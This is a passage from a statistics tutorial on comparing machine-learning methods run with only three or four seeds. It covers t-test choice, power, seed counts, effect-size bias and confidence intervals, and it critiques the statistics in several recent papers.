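t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

With equal numbers of runs, Student's and Welch's t-tests give the same t and differ only in the degrees of freedom. With three runs per method, Student's test always uses four degrees of freedom, while Welch's uses between two and four, closer to two when one method accounts for most of the variance.

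The comparison of STaR with majority voting shows how much the choice of test can matter. On the medium-difficulty problems, the standard deviation of the changes was 0.75 points for STaR and 3.5 for majority voting. With t = 2.87, Student's test gives p = 0.046 and Welch's gives about 0.09. The paired t-test gives 0.11, and the exact tests give 0.10 and 0.25. Someone who chose the test after seeing these numbers could pick Student's and report a significant result.

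De Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, simulated 100,000 samples per setting to measure the error rates of Student's and Welch's t-tests. With three runs per group and one group's variance 16 times the other's, Student's test gave false positives 8.3% of the time and Welch's 5.5%. Welch's test has somewhat less power. When the variances were equal, it detected a true difference of two standard deviations 37% of the time, compared with 46% for Student's test.

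Unequal group sizes are riskier. When the noisier group had two runs and the steadier one had five, Student's test gave false positives in 27% of cases and Welch's in 10%. Adding baseline runs that take little compute can therefore make a t-test's false positives more frequent if the new method's results vary more than the baseline's.

Statisticians disagree about which version should be the default. *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test* (2017) argues that equal variances are rare in practice. De Winter disagrees in *Supplementary data for the paper "Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test"* (2025), which reports inflated false-positive rates for Welch's test on skewed data. For machine learning, where a new method may well be less stable than an old one, the 2013 results favour Welch's test when the groups are the same size.

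### Skewed scores and collapsed runs

Training runs sometimes fail, which gives the scores a long lower tail or two separate clusters. De Winter tested this kind of departure from normality using a strongly skewed distribution and three runs per group.

| Test | False positives, normal scores | False positives, skewed scores |
|---|---|---|
| One-sample t-test, equivalent to the paired test | 5.0% | 15.3% |
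| Student's t-test | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Welch's t-test | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Student's t-test on ranks | 9.9% | 9.9% |

The one-sample test fails because three runs usually miss the long tail. They cluster on one side of the true average, so the estimated standard deviation is too small and t is too large. Adding runs helps slowly, and the rate was still 13.9% with 15 runs. The unpaired tests work here because both groups had the same skew, which largely cancels when we subtract one average from the other. For the same reason, a paired test is most likely to fail when only one of the two methods sometimes collapses.

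The invented method from the previous section is an extreme case. Its average gain is zero, but it wins on all three seeds in 73% of experiments. If the gains in those experiments are nearly equal, the t-test result is significant in almost all of them.

The last row of the table shows that converting scores to ranks does not make a t-test safe. If all three new runs beat all three baseline runs, a t-test on the ranks returns p = 0.021. But by chance alone, all three runs of one method beat all three of the other 10% of the time, counting both directions, which explains the false-positive rate.

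Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran similar simulations with normal, skewed and two-cluster distributions, and with 192 real runs of each of two algorithms. Welch's test was among the most robust, but it still gave false positives in about 10% of comparisons between a normal distribution and a skewed one with a larger spread, even with many runs. The rate also exceeded 5% for two-cluster scores with fewer than ten runs per method. These results are consistent with de Winter's lower rates, because the two groups in that study had identical skew.

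Colas and colleagues also found high false-positive rates for permutation tests on small samples and advise against using them with fewer than ten runs. That finding cannot apply to the exact version with three runs per method, because its p-value is never below 0.10, so their program must have applied a looser rule.

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm, with the same settings, on a simulated running task. Welch's test gave p = 0.031, a false positive. A test with a threshold of 0.05 should give a false positive one time in twenty, so a single case is weak evidence that the test is unreliable. The paper also reports a more informative experiment, which repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into two random groups. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave false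 positives somewhat more than 5% of the time.

Both papers recommend a stricter threshold, and the 2019 paper suggests 0.01. With three pairs, this makes significance much harder to reach, because t must exceed 9.92 instead of 4.30.

De Winter found no objection in principle to a t-test with as few as two observations per group. He quotes older advice from the statistician Sidney Siegel to use nonparametric tests for samples as small as six unless the population's distribution is known exactly. With three pairs, none of those tests can reach significance at the 0.05 level. A researcher who uses the t-test is relying on outside knowledge of how the scores are distributed, and the best source of that knowledge is a large set of earlier runs on the same task.

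### The smallest detectable difference

Power depends on the true difference, the noise, the number of runs and the significance threshold. For a paired t-test with three pairs and a two-sided threshold of 0.05, it has a simple formula:

power = 1 − 0.95 × exp(−0.146 D²),

where D is the true difference divided by the true standard deviation of the paired differences. A difference of one standard deviation gives 18% power and a difference of two gives 47%. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%, which takes D = 3.26. At a threshold of 0.01 it would take 7.3.

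The next table gives the smallest difference, in standard deviations, that each test detects with 80% power, assuming normal scores and, for the unpaired test, equal variances. If the relevant standard deviation is one percentage point, the entries can be read as percentage points.

| Runs per method | Paired: in standard deviations of the paired differences | Unpaired: in standard deviations of the scores | Correlation above which pairing detects smaller differences |
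|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.26 | 3.07 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 2.13 | 2.38 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 1.68 | 2.02 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.32 | 0.12 |

Going from three runs to four reduces by a third the smallest difference the paired test can detect. The unpaired column is for Student's t-test. For Welch's test, the difference must be somewhat larger, about 3.5 standard deviations with three runs.

The two middle columns use different units. If two methods each have a standard deviation of one point and their paired scores are uncorrelated, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.41 points. With three seeds, the paired test then needs a true difference of 4.6 points, while the unpaired test needs 3.1. Pairing reduces the degrees of freedom, and it compensates for that loss only if the shared seed and data split make both scores rise and fall together. With three seeds, the correlation between paired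 scores must exceed 0.56 for the paired test to detect a smaller difference than the unpaired test, and three runs are too few to estimate that correlation.

Large-sample approximations understate the smallest difference a t-test can reliably detect with so few seeds. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), which tests changes to the attention mechanism of neural networks, approximates this difference as 2.9 standard deviations of the paired differences divided by √n. That is about right for 30 pairs. With three pairs it gives 1.67 standard deviations, about half the correct figure, and the test would detect a true difference of that size only 37% of the time.

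*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) reports detectable differences calculated correctly for three seeds. Zhang trained a language-model agent in a simulated household with each of seven signals, using three seeds per signal, and scored every run on 128 held-out tasks. One signal rewarded only the final outcome. The other six gave credit to individual steps, and in three of these Zhang deliberately shuffled or inverted the credit. The detectable differences below are for one-sided tests with 80% power, first at a threshold of 0.05 and then at the stricter threshold for six tests.

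| Comparison | Observed difference, in points | Standard deviation of paired differences | Detectable, one test | Detectable, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight credit against the same credit shuffled | −2.34 | 5.5 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Judge's credit against the same credit shuffled | +3.65 | 12.1 | 27.8 | 68.6 |
| Hindsight credit against outcome only | −7.03 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 19.3 |
| Judge's credit against outcome only | +0.52 | 8.2 | 18.9 | 46.5 |
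| Inverted hindsight credit against hindsight credit | −7.29 | 15.8 | 36.4 | 89.7 |
| Credit limited to pivotal steps against outcome only | −6.25 | 8.2 | 18.7 | 46.2 |

A two-sided test would raise the first row's 12.6 points to 18. The untrained agent already solved 42% of the tasks, so no method could have improved by the 68.6 or 89.7 points in the last column. Zhang therefore calls all six comparisons inconclusive and does not claim that the training signals are equally good. The fifth row is noisy because one of the three runs with inverted credit collapsed to 9%, while the other two scored about 40%.

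Counting test items as if they were runs makes an experiment look more sensitive. If Zhang had treated the three seeds' 384 task results as independent pairs, the detectable difference would have been about 7 points, a figure Zhang calls optimistic. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors with three seeds per condition, likewise reports a detectable difference in its accuracy measure of 0.9 points when it pools the videos and 1.5 when it counts seeds.

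### How many seeds are enough

The usual planning formula for an unpaired comparison, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos used for their Greek reasoning model, is

n = 2 × ((1.96 + z) × σ / Δ)² runs per method,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, Δ is the difference to detect, and z is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. With 90% power and σ = 4.4 points from three seeds, it gives the 11 and 40 seeds per method mentioned earlier, for differences of 6.3 and 3.2 points. At 80% power the formula gives 8 and 30. It treats σ as known, and allowing for its estimation from the same runs raises the 11 to 12 and the 8 to 9.

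The uncertainty in σ is a bigger problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval for σ of 2.3 to 27.7 points. The required number of seeds grows with the square of σ, so detecting their largest effect could take anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds per method.

Colas and colleagues (2018) calculated that detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations takes 17 runs per method. If a pilot had underestimated the standard deviation by 40%, the same calculation would have given only 7. When scores are normally distributed, a five-run pilot underestimates the standard deviation by at least 40% about one time in six, and a three-run pilot does so about three times in ten. Colas and colleagues recommend 20 pilot runs, which is more than most entire experiments have.

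*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in a memory that an AI agent writes for itself, reports the correlation between results that shared a seed. With 44 seeds, the correlation was between 0.64 and 0.67, a strong seed effect. In a three-seed subset of the same data, it was between 0.08 and 0.17.

The number of seeds needed also depends on the metric, even for the same trained models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser with six seeds and measured how unequally it served different groups of speakers. One of their measures is the worst-served group's error rate divided by the best-served group's.

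| Groups compared by | Standard deviation of the ratio | Seeds to detect a change of 0.5 | Seeds to detect a change of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.193 | 3 | 1 |
| Ethnicity | 0.278 | 5 | 2 |
| Accent | 1.219 | 94 | 24 |

The entries are for 80% power. The formula returns the "1", but a t-test is impossible with a single run per method because there is no estimate of noise. Ginjala and colleagues describe the numbers as accurate only to an order of magnitude and take the 94 to mean "more than anyone will train". When they roughly doubled the training data, the number of seeds needed for ethnicity fell from five to one, so a seed count from one setting may not carry over to another.

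As a general guide for unpaired runs, detecting a difference of two standard deviations takes 6 runs per method, one standard deviation takes 17, and half a standard deviation takes 64. Colas and colleagues arrived at similar but rounder numbers from their 2019 simulations: 5 to 10, 20 and 100.

### Why significant results from three seeds exaggerate

The standardised effect size for paired data, d_z, is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. With three pairs, p is below 0.05 only if the observed d_z exceeds 2.48. The threshold is 1.59 with four pairs, 1.24 with five and 0.72 with ten. These thresholds don't depend on the true effect, so if the true d_z is 1, every significant result from three pairs overstates it by a factor of at least 2.48.

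The raw difference suffers less. The following figures come from the same normal model as the power formula.

| True difference, in standard deviations of the paired differences | Power with three pairs | Smallest significant d_z, relative to the truth | Average significant raw difference, relative to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 18% | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 47% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
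| 3 | 75% | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The last two columns differ because, with three pairs, a result is usually significant because the noise estimate is unusually small. When the true difference is one standard deviation, the estimated variance in significant experiments averages only 17% of the true value. Papers that report these significant results overstate the gain by about 40% on average and understate the variation between seeds by much more. When the true difference is half a standard deviation, about 6% of significant results have the wrong sign.

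Low power also raises the share of significant results that are false. Suppose half of all new methods improve on their baselines by one standard deviation and the other half make no difference. With three pairs, the test is significant for 18% of the first group and 5% of the second, so about 22% of the significant results are false. At 80% power, the share would be 6%.

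## Choosing and computing the effect size

The raw difference is the simplest effect size and works well even with three or four runs. Standardised effect sizes such as Cohen's d divide the raw difference by a standard deviation, which can't be estimated well from so few runs.

### The raw difference

If both methods have the same number of runs, the raw difference is the same whether or not the runs are paired. For STaR against majority voting on the medium-difficulty problems, it is 6.0 points. Over many repetitions, the average raw difference equals the true difference however few runs each experiment has, provided that researchers report it whether or not it is significant. Users can also weigh it against the resources the method requires.

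The main weakness of a raw difference is that a point doesn't always mean the same thing. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy removes half of the errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes one in fifty. Some metrics also have units that are hard to interpret. *Debate2Create* (2026), in which language models design simulated robots by debating, scores a robot by adding up its distance from the starting point over every time step. A score of 47,084 means little on its own, so the paper divides it by the standard robot's score and reports that the new design scores about 3.2 times as high on one task. This ratio is easy to understand, and calculating it doesn't require an estimate of the noise between seeds.

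Researchers standardise differences so that they can pool studies that measure the same thing on different scales. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric standardized mean difference and its application to meta-analysis*, give the example of depression questionnaires, one of which has a maximum score of 63 while another can exceed 80. Blood pressure doesn't need standardising because everyone measures it in the same unit. Two methods tested on one benchmark also share a unit, so the difference between them doesn't need standardising either. Standardised differences are still useful for calculating power, as in the previous section, and for comparing effects across metrics as different as chrF++ and bits per byte.

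### Four formulas and one set of scores

M₁ and M₀ are the average scores of the new method and the baseline, s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of their scores across runs, and n₁ and n₀ are their numbers of runs.

*Cohen's d* divides by the pooled standard deviation:

d = (M₁ − M₀) / s_p, where s_p = √(((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²) / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)).

*d_z*, the paired version, divides the mean paired difference by the standard deviation of the paired differences:

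d_z = mean difference / s_D.

*Glass's delta* divides by the standard deviation of one method only, usually the baseline:

Δ = (M₁ − M₀) / s₀.

Glass's delta divides the difference in means by the baseline's standard deviation, so it puts the effect sizes of several new methods on the same scale. It is most attractive when the baseline has many more runs than the new methods. With three runs each for the baseline and a new method, it discards half of the information about noise.

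Shi and colleagues point out that Cohen's d assumes both methods have the same true standard deviation, so it doesn't estimate a clearly defined quantity when the standard deviations differ. They propose dividing the difference in means by a weighted geometric average of the two standard deviations, which is √(s₁ × s₀) when the weights are equal.

The choice of divisor matters for STaR and majority voting because one is much noisier than the other. The raw difference is 6.0 points in every row below. The last column includes the small-sample correction explained in the section on bias.

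| Effect size | Divisor | Divisor, in points | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d_z | Standard deviation of the paired differences | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Glass's delta | Majority voting's standard deviation | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Cohen's d | Pooled standard deviation | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Geometric version | Geometric average of the two | 1.6 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Glass's delta, with STaR as the reference | STaR's standard deviation | 0.75 | 7.9 | 4.5 |

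A paper could report a standardised effect size anywhere from 0.9 to 7.9 for these six scores, so readers can interpret the number only if the paper names the divisor.

Many papers write "Cohen's d" when they have calculated d_z. If both methods vary equally and r is the correlation between paired scores, then

d_z = d / √(2(1 − r)).

d_z equals d only when r is 0.5. It is 0.71 times d when r is 0 and 2.2 times d when r is 0.9.

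By default, NumPy divides by n instead of n − 1 when it calculates a standard deviation. With three runs, this makes the standard deviation 18% too small and the effect size 22% too large.

### The probability that one run beats another

Someone who will train a model only once may want to know how likely the new method is to beat the baseline. With unpaired runs, they can estimate this probability by comparing every run of the new method with every baseline run and taking the share of wins, counting each tie as half a win. Three runs per method give nine comparisons. STaR wins all nine, so the estimate is 100%. *Cliff's delta*, which some papers report, is the share of wins minus the share of losses.

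The count is crude at this size because, even when the methods are identical, every run of one beats every run of the other in 10% of experiments. If the scores are normal with equal spread, a smoother estimate is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For the two Llama models in the first section, d was 0.93, or 0.74 after correction. The corrected value gives a probability of about 70% that a new run of the larger model beats one of the smaller.

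For paired runs, the formula is Φ(d_z). These probabilities are easier to understand than d, but like d, they don't show how large the gain is. For example, a method that always wins by 0.01 points has a probability of 100%.

### Why three runs inflate the ratio

The three gains in the preference-optimisation pilot have a mean of 0.0233 and a standard deviation of 0.0185, so d_z = 1.26. But d_z overestimates the true value on average, because the standard deviation is in the denominator. Underestimating the standard deviation by 50% doubles d_z, while overestimating it by 50% reduces d_z by only a third.

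The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. Suppose the paired differences are normal with true mean μ and true standard deviation σ. Their observed mean and standard deviation are then independent of each other, so the average of d_z is μ times the average of 1/s_D. With three pairs, x = (s_D/σ)² follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the average of σ/s_D is

∫₀^∞ x^(−1/2) e^(−x) dx = √π ≈ 1.77.

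So d_z from three pairs is on average 77% too large. The statistician Larry Hedges worked out the general correction in 1981. With ν degrees of freedom, multiplying the effect size by

J(ν) = √(2/ν) × Γ(ν/2) / Γ((ν − 1)/2)

removes the bias, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Cohen's d multiplied by this factor is Hedges' g. The approximation J(ν) ≈ 1 − 3/(4ν − 1) is accurate even here, giving 0.571 instead of 0.564 for three pairs.

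Gross and Möller (2023), in *Some Additional Remarks on Statistical Properties of Cohen's d from Linear Regression*, also give the variance of the uncorrected effect size:

Var = ν/(ν − 2) × v² + (ν/(ν − 2) − 1/J(ν)²) × δ².

Here δ is the true effect size, and v² is 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ for two groups and 1/n for d_z. The last column of the table shows how much the corrected estimate varies between experiments when δ is 1, calculated with this formula.

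| Runs | Degrees of freedom | Correction factor | Average overstatement without it | Standard deviation of the corrected estimate, true value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pairs | 2 | 0.564 | 77% | infinite |
| 4 pairs | 3 | 0.724 | 38% | 0.98 |
| 3 against 3 | 4 | 0.798 | 25% | 1.06 |
| 4 against 4 | 6 | 0.869 | 15% | 0.84 |
| 10 pairs | 9 | 0.914 | 9% | 0.43 |

The correction reduces the pilot's effect size from 1.26 to about 0.71. A common mistake is to use the unpaired degrees of freedom for paired data. With three pairs, this gives a correction factor of 0.80 instead of 0.56, which would make the pilot's corrected effect size 1.01.

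The formula for the variance fails at two degrees of freedom because the variance really is infinite. It depends on the average of 1/s_D², and for three pairs this is proportional to

∫₀^∞ x^(−1) e^(−x) dx,

which has no finite value. The chance that s_D is less than σ/k is about 1/k², and in those experiments d_z² is more than k² times as large as it would be with the true σ. Rarer and rarer accidents therefore keep adding similar amounts to the average of d_z², and the total grows without limit. About one in 300 three-seed comparisons between identical methods gives a d_z beyond 10 in either direction. Glass's delta has the same problem when the baseline has three runs.

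With three runs, the estimate of d_z has infinite variance, and multiplying it by 0.564 doesn't change that. The corrected estimate is right on average only because a few very large values balance many low ones. When the true d_z is 1, the corrected estimate falls below 1 in about 70% of experiments. The uncorrected estimate falls below 0.5 in 18% of them, exceeds 2 in 25% and exceeds 5 in 5%. The confidence interval for d_z is therefore wide.

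All these figures assume normal differences. If rounding makes all three differences equal, d_z does not exist.

### "Small", "medium" and "large" when nothing differs

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Machine-learning papers often use these labels, and some add "very large" for values above 1.2. The next table shows how often an uncorrected effect size passes each threshold, in either direction, when the methods do not differ.

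| Absolute effect size above | 3 pairs | 4 pairs | 3 against 3 | 4 against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 76% | 72% | 82% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 39% | 57% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 21% | 38% | 30% |
| 1.2 | 17% | 10% | 22% | 14% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 3% | 7% | 3% |

When a method is compared with itself on fresh seeds, the median absolute d_z from three pairs is 0.47, which is about a "medium" effect. The correction helps, but 13% of such comparisons with three pairs and 11% with four still exceed 0.8. The pilot's uncorrected d_z of 1.26 would count as very large, but identical methods give a value at least that extreme about 16% of the time.

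### Whether an effect size says more than a p-value

Two recent papers use effect sizes because their significance tests are weak with only three seeds. *Train, Test, Re-evaluate* (Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan, 2026) studies how to detect workers' hands near a saw. It uses an image generator to add gloves, jewelry and tattoos to photographs of hands. One detector, trained on real and edited images together and then on real images alone, beat a detector trained only on real images by 8.7 points of mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure for object detection. The paired t-test gave p = 0.071.

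Bhardwaj and colleagues note that even a large effect can miss significance with three seeds, so they report a d of 2.06, calculated as d_z, and describe it as independent of n. The true d_z does stay the same as runs are added, while t grows with √n. But the estimate's bias and scatter depend heavily on n, and correcting for the bias reduces the 2.06 to 1.16.

Nor does d_z add evidence to the p-value. With three pairs, d_z = t/√3, so each can be calculated from the other:

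p = 1 − |d_z| / √(d_z² + 2/3).

A d_z of 2.06 gives p = 0.070, and the printed value is 0.071. The same formula reproduces every p-value in the table to within rounding.

Bhardwaj and colleagues sensibly advise reading a d above 0.8 with p above 0.05 as a large standardised effect that could still be due to chance. With three pairs, this category covers every d_z from 0.8 to 2.48, and a quarter of comparisons between identical methods would fall in it. Seven of the study's sixteen comparisons fall in it. Bhardwaj and colleagues also describe the opposite case, a significant result with d below 0.2, as detectable but trivial. That result requires about 100 pairs, so it cannot occur with three seeds.

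*Debate2Create* compares its robot designs with those of three other methods on five tasks. Its appendix argues that with n = 3, Hedges' g is more informative than a p-value, because a g above 2 indicates a consistent advantage across seeds even when the test lacks power. The paper is otherwise careful. It describes its tests as descriptive and refers readers to the individual scores, which it prints.

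A large g and a small p-value from a t-test both reflect consistency. With three runs per method, g is 0.65 times Student's t, so g exceeds 2 exactly when Student's test gives p below 0.037. The paper's rule for g is therefore close to an ordinary significance threshold. The match isn't exact because the paper uses Welch's test, whose p-values also depend on how unequal the two variances are.

The printed scores also show how unstable g is. On the Hopper task, the new method scored 1.56, 1.40 and 1.56 times the default robot's result, and Eureka, which redesigns only the robot's training reward, scored 0.88, 0.79 and 0.87. These six scores give g = 7.1, but the paper prints 3.66. On the Swimmer task, the scores give about 86, but the paper prints 20.04. Eureka had five runs and the table of scores lists only three, which might account for part of the gap, but the discrepancies are also large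 for a method with only three runs. The average scores agree in both tables, at about 1.5 for the new method and 0.85 for Eureka on Hopper, and 9.3 and 1.0 on Swimmer, so a reader of the raw results would reach the same conclusion from either table.

On the Walker2D task, one rival method scored exactly zero with every seed, apparently because its robots could not stay upright. Because these scores did not vary, the pooled standard deviation is smaller and g is larger. The paper's g of 7.58 for this comparison is much less informative than the fact that the rival's robots made no progress.

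### What the divisor measures

Cohen's d divides the difference in means by a standard deviation. In psychology, this is usually the standard deviation between people, so d expresses the treatment effect relative to how much people ordinarily differ, which is often of interest. In machine-learning comparisons, it is usually the standard deviation between seeds, so d measures how consistently one method beats another. A tiny gain can therefore have a very large d if results vary little between seeds.

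Three results from earlier sections illustrate this. Training on a larger model's solutions raised competition accuracy by 14.5 points, with a d_z of 10.3. STaR's gain of 6.0 points over the untrained model has a d_z of 8.0. The warm-up stage before pretraining added only 1.8 points, but it has the highest d_z, 15.9, because its three gains are so similar. Those gains are rounded to one decimal, so the d_z without rounding could be anywhere from about 11 to 31.

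Researchers can also raise d without improving the method. If the models' answers are partly random, evaluating each model more times makes its score less noisy, so the divisor in d shrinks while the expected gain stays the same.

The largest effect sizes come from experiments with very little noise. In *MAT-Cell* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026), several language-model agents debate which type of cell a pattern of gene activity came from. The system reached 82.5% accuracy on mouse data, against 38.7% for the same language model with a single prompt, and the paper reports d = 59.38 for this difference. d is this large because the standard deviation between runs was only about 0.74 points, and 43.8 divided by 0.74 is about 59. Small-sample bias doesn't explain it, since there were 30 runs.

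The gain is large, but the effect size is 59 mostly because rerunning the same models on the same data gives nearly the same accuracy. Yang and colleagues conclude from their effect sizes that the study has ample power against all its baselines. That is true for detecting differences between methods rerun on the same data, but it doesn't establish how the methods would compare on new tissues or datasets.

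Their own tests suggest a less extreme effect. Against GPT-4.1 on the mouse data, they report d = 17.01, a "very large" effect, but their paired t of 2.89 with 29 degrees of freedom corresponds to a d_z of only 0.53, a "medium" one. To give that t with the reported mean difference of 11 points, the paired differences would need a standard deviation of about 21 points. Scores that vary by around a point between runs cannot produce that much spread, so the t-test must have used a different unit of replication from the effect size.

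A divisor can also be too large for the question. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) compared a new measure of sentence similarity with the usual one, cosine similarity. Both use the lists of numbers that language models assign to sentences. Across 11 models and seven datasets, the new measure agreed better with human ratings in 71 of the 77 comparisons, tied in five and did worse in one. But Cohen's d was 0.027, which counts as negligible.

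Ai correctly explains that the improvement is small compared with the large differences between models. The average improvement was 0.292 points, and the scores ranged from about 32 to 87, so the divisor for the effect size was roughly 11 points. The standard deviation of the 77 improvements was only 0.356 points, and dividing by that instead gives a d_z of 0.82.

The 0.027 is a reasonable measure of how much the similarity measure matters compared with the choice of model and dataset, and the 0.82 of whether the improvement is consistent. Neither shows whether 0.292 points is worth having. Ai also interprets an effect size of 0.835 from the signed-rank test as substantial practical significance, but a value based only on ranks does not measure how large the improvements are.

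### When the formula moves the answer

Sankar, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Questions the Right Way*, handle effect sizes from a tiny sample more carefully than most. They built an assistant that questions users about a task and then writes a detailed prompt for them. Four people each did a task with and without it. With the assistant, the share of recommended elements in their prompts rose from 42% to 91%, and their workload fell from 39.6 to 21.7 on a scale of 0 to 100.

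| Outcome | Raw difference | Pooled standard deviation as divisor | Standard deviation of the differences as divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of prompts | +49 points | 9.69 | 5.38 |
| Workload | −17.9 points | −2.60 | −3.95 |

Changing the formula nearly halves the effect on completeness and makes the effect on workload about 50% larger. Sankar and colleagues attribute the disagreement to estimating a variance with three degrees of freedom. Having so few degrees of freedom makes all four values unreliable, but the formulas would usually disagree with any number of participants because they measure different things. They match only if the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.5. The printed effect sizes imply a correlation of about −0.6 for completeness and +0.8 for workload, but four people are far too few to establish either correlation.

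Sankar and colleagues apply the small-sample correction with the paired degrees of freedom, and warn that a d of 9.69 doesn't mean the effect is that large in the wider population. They treat the direction of change as their main evidence. All four people improved on both outcomes, and a small denominator can't inflate that count. But neither the count nor the exact tests measure how large a consistent gain is. Reporting the four differences and their average in the original units shows both the direction and the size.

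They also decline to use their effect sizes to plan a larger study, because inflated estimates would make that study too small. If the estimated d_z is 77% too high, the planned study will have about a third of the runs it needs.

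## Putting a confidence interval on three or four differences

A *t interval* around the raw difference is the best default for three or four paired runs. It is in the metric's units, is quick to calculate, and contains the true difference in 95% of experiments if the differences are normally distributed. An interval for d_z takes more work and is harder to interpret. Bootstrap intervals, which many papers report, are much too narrow with so few runs.

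*Coverage* is the share of repeated experiments in which an interval contains the true value.

### The t interval for the raw difference

The interval is

mean ± multiplier × s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and n is the number of pairs. The multiplier comes from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 4.303 for three pairs and 3.182 for four. The familiar 1.96 is right only when s comes from a large number of runs.

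In the preference-optimisation pilot, the mean difference was 0.0233 and its standard error was 0.0107. The interval is 0.0233 ± 4.303 × 0.0107, or −0.023 to 0.069. Afrin and Shihab conclude that this is too wide to establish either a reliable improvement or practical equivalence. With a multiplier of 1.96, the interval would run from 0.002 to 0.044, and the same three differences would look like a clear gain.

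| Pairs | Multiplier | Half-width, in units of s | Coverage if 1.96 is the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.303 | 2.48 | 81% |
| 4 | 3.182 | 1.59 | 86% |
| 5 | 2.776 | 1.24 | 88% |
| 6 | 2.571 | 1.05 | 89% |
| 10 | 2.262 | 0.72 | 92% |

A fourth pair makes the interval 36% narrower for the same s. No later pair helps as much.

The interval's width also depends on luck, because it is proportional to s. In the middle 90% of three-pair experiments, the half-width ranges from 0.56 to 4.3 times the true standard deviation of the differences. The 95% coverage is an average over all possible widths. Intervals at the narrow end of that range contain the true difference only 67% of the time. An unusually narrow interval from three seeds is therefore somewhat suspect, unless earlier runs on the same task also varied very little.

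For unpaired runs, the standard error and the degrees of freedom come from Student's or Welch's test. With three runs per method, Student's multiplier is 2.776 and Welch's lies between 2.776 and 4.303. The choice matters when comparing STaR with majority voting on the medium-difficulty problems, where the raw difference is 6.0 points. Student's interval, from 0.2 to 11.7, excludes zero, but Welch's (−2.3 to 14.2) and the paired interval (−3.4 to 15.4) include it.

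Like the t-test, the t interval is less reliable with skewed data. In De Winter's simulations, the one-sample t-test gave 15.3% false positives with three skewed values, which implies that the interval's coverage is about 85%.

Some recent papers already use t intervals. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) tests whether a language model can pass on a preference, such as a favourite animal, through training data that never mentions it. The paper gives 95% t intervals across five fine-tuning seeds per condition, and reports that the seeds changed the initial adapter weights and the order of the training data. All five runs used the same generated dataset, so the intervals leave out any variation from generating the data again.

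### An interval for d_z

The observed d_z varies asymmetrically around its true value, so a symmetric "estimate ± margin" interval doesn't suit it. The exact method uses the *noncentral t distribution*, which describes how t varies between experiments when the true difference isn't zero. The shape of this distribution depends on the degrees of freedom and the *noncentrality parameter* δ, which for paired data is √n times the true d_z.

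The method tries out different values of δ and keeps those under which the observed t would not be surprisingly high or low. Gross and Möller set out the procedure for two groups, and it works the same way for pairs. For the pilot, the steps are:

1. Calculate t = √3 × d_z = 1.732 × 1.261 = 2.18.
2. Find the δ at which a t of 2.18 or higher would occur in only 2.5% of experiments. This is −0.69.
3. Find the δ at which a t of 2.18 or lower would occur in only 2.5% of experiments. This is 4.88.
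4. Divide both by √3 to get the interval for the true d_z, −0.40 to 2.82.

Steps 2 and 3 normally need software, but with three pairs the probability has a closed form. For positive t, the share of experiments with a result of t or lower is

F(t; δ) = Φ(−δ) + r × exp(−δ² / (t² + 2)) × Φ(rδ), where r = t / √(t² + 2).

The lower limit is the δ that makes this probability 0.975, and the upper limit is the δ that makes it 0.025. Both can be found with a spreadsheet. At δ = 0 the pilot gives 0.920, which is less than 0.975, so the lower limit is below zero.

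In Cohen's terms, the pilot's interval runs from a small effect in the wrong direction to one far beyond "very large". An interval for d_z is wide even when the evidence is strong. STaR's three gains over the untrained model have a t interval of 4.2 to 7.9 points, but the matching interval for d_z runs from 1.15 to 15.5. The three runs therefore measure the gain fairly well, but its size relative to the noise only very roughly.

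For Cohen's d from unpaired runs, the degrees of freedom are n₁ + n₀ − 2, and the last step multiplies the limits by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) instead of dividing them by √n.

Two details in *Effect sizes of the differences between means without assuming the variance equality* (Aoki, Ito and Shimada, 2019) can mislead with three or four pairs. The first is its advice to multiply the confidence limits by the small-sample correction factor when reporting the corrected effect size. The limits already refer to the true d_z, so they need no correction. With three pairs and a true d_z of 1, multiplying them by 0.564 would cut the coverage from 95% to about 77%. The second is that its formulas for a single set of values, which is what paired differences are, contain √(n − 1) where √n belongs. This would change the pilot's interval to −0.61 to 2.99, before any correction. The error shrinks quickly as n grows.

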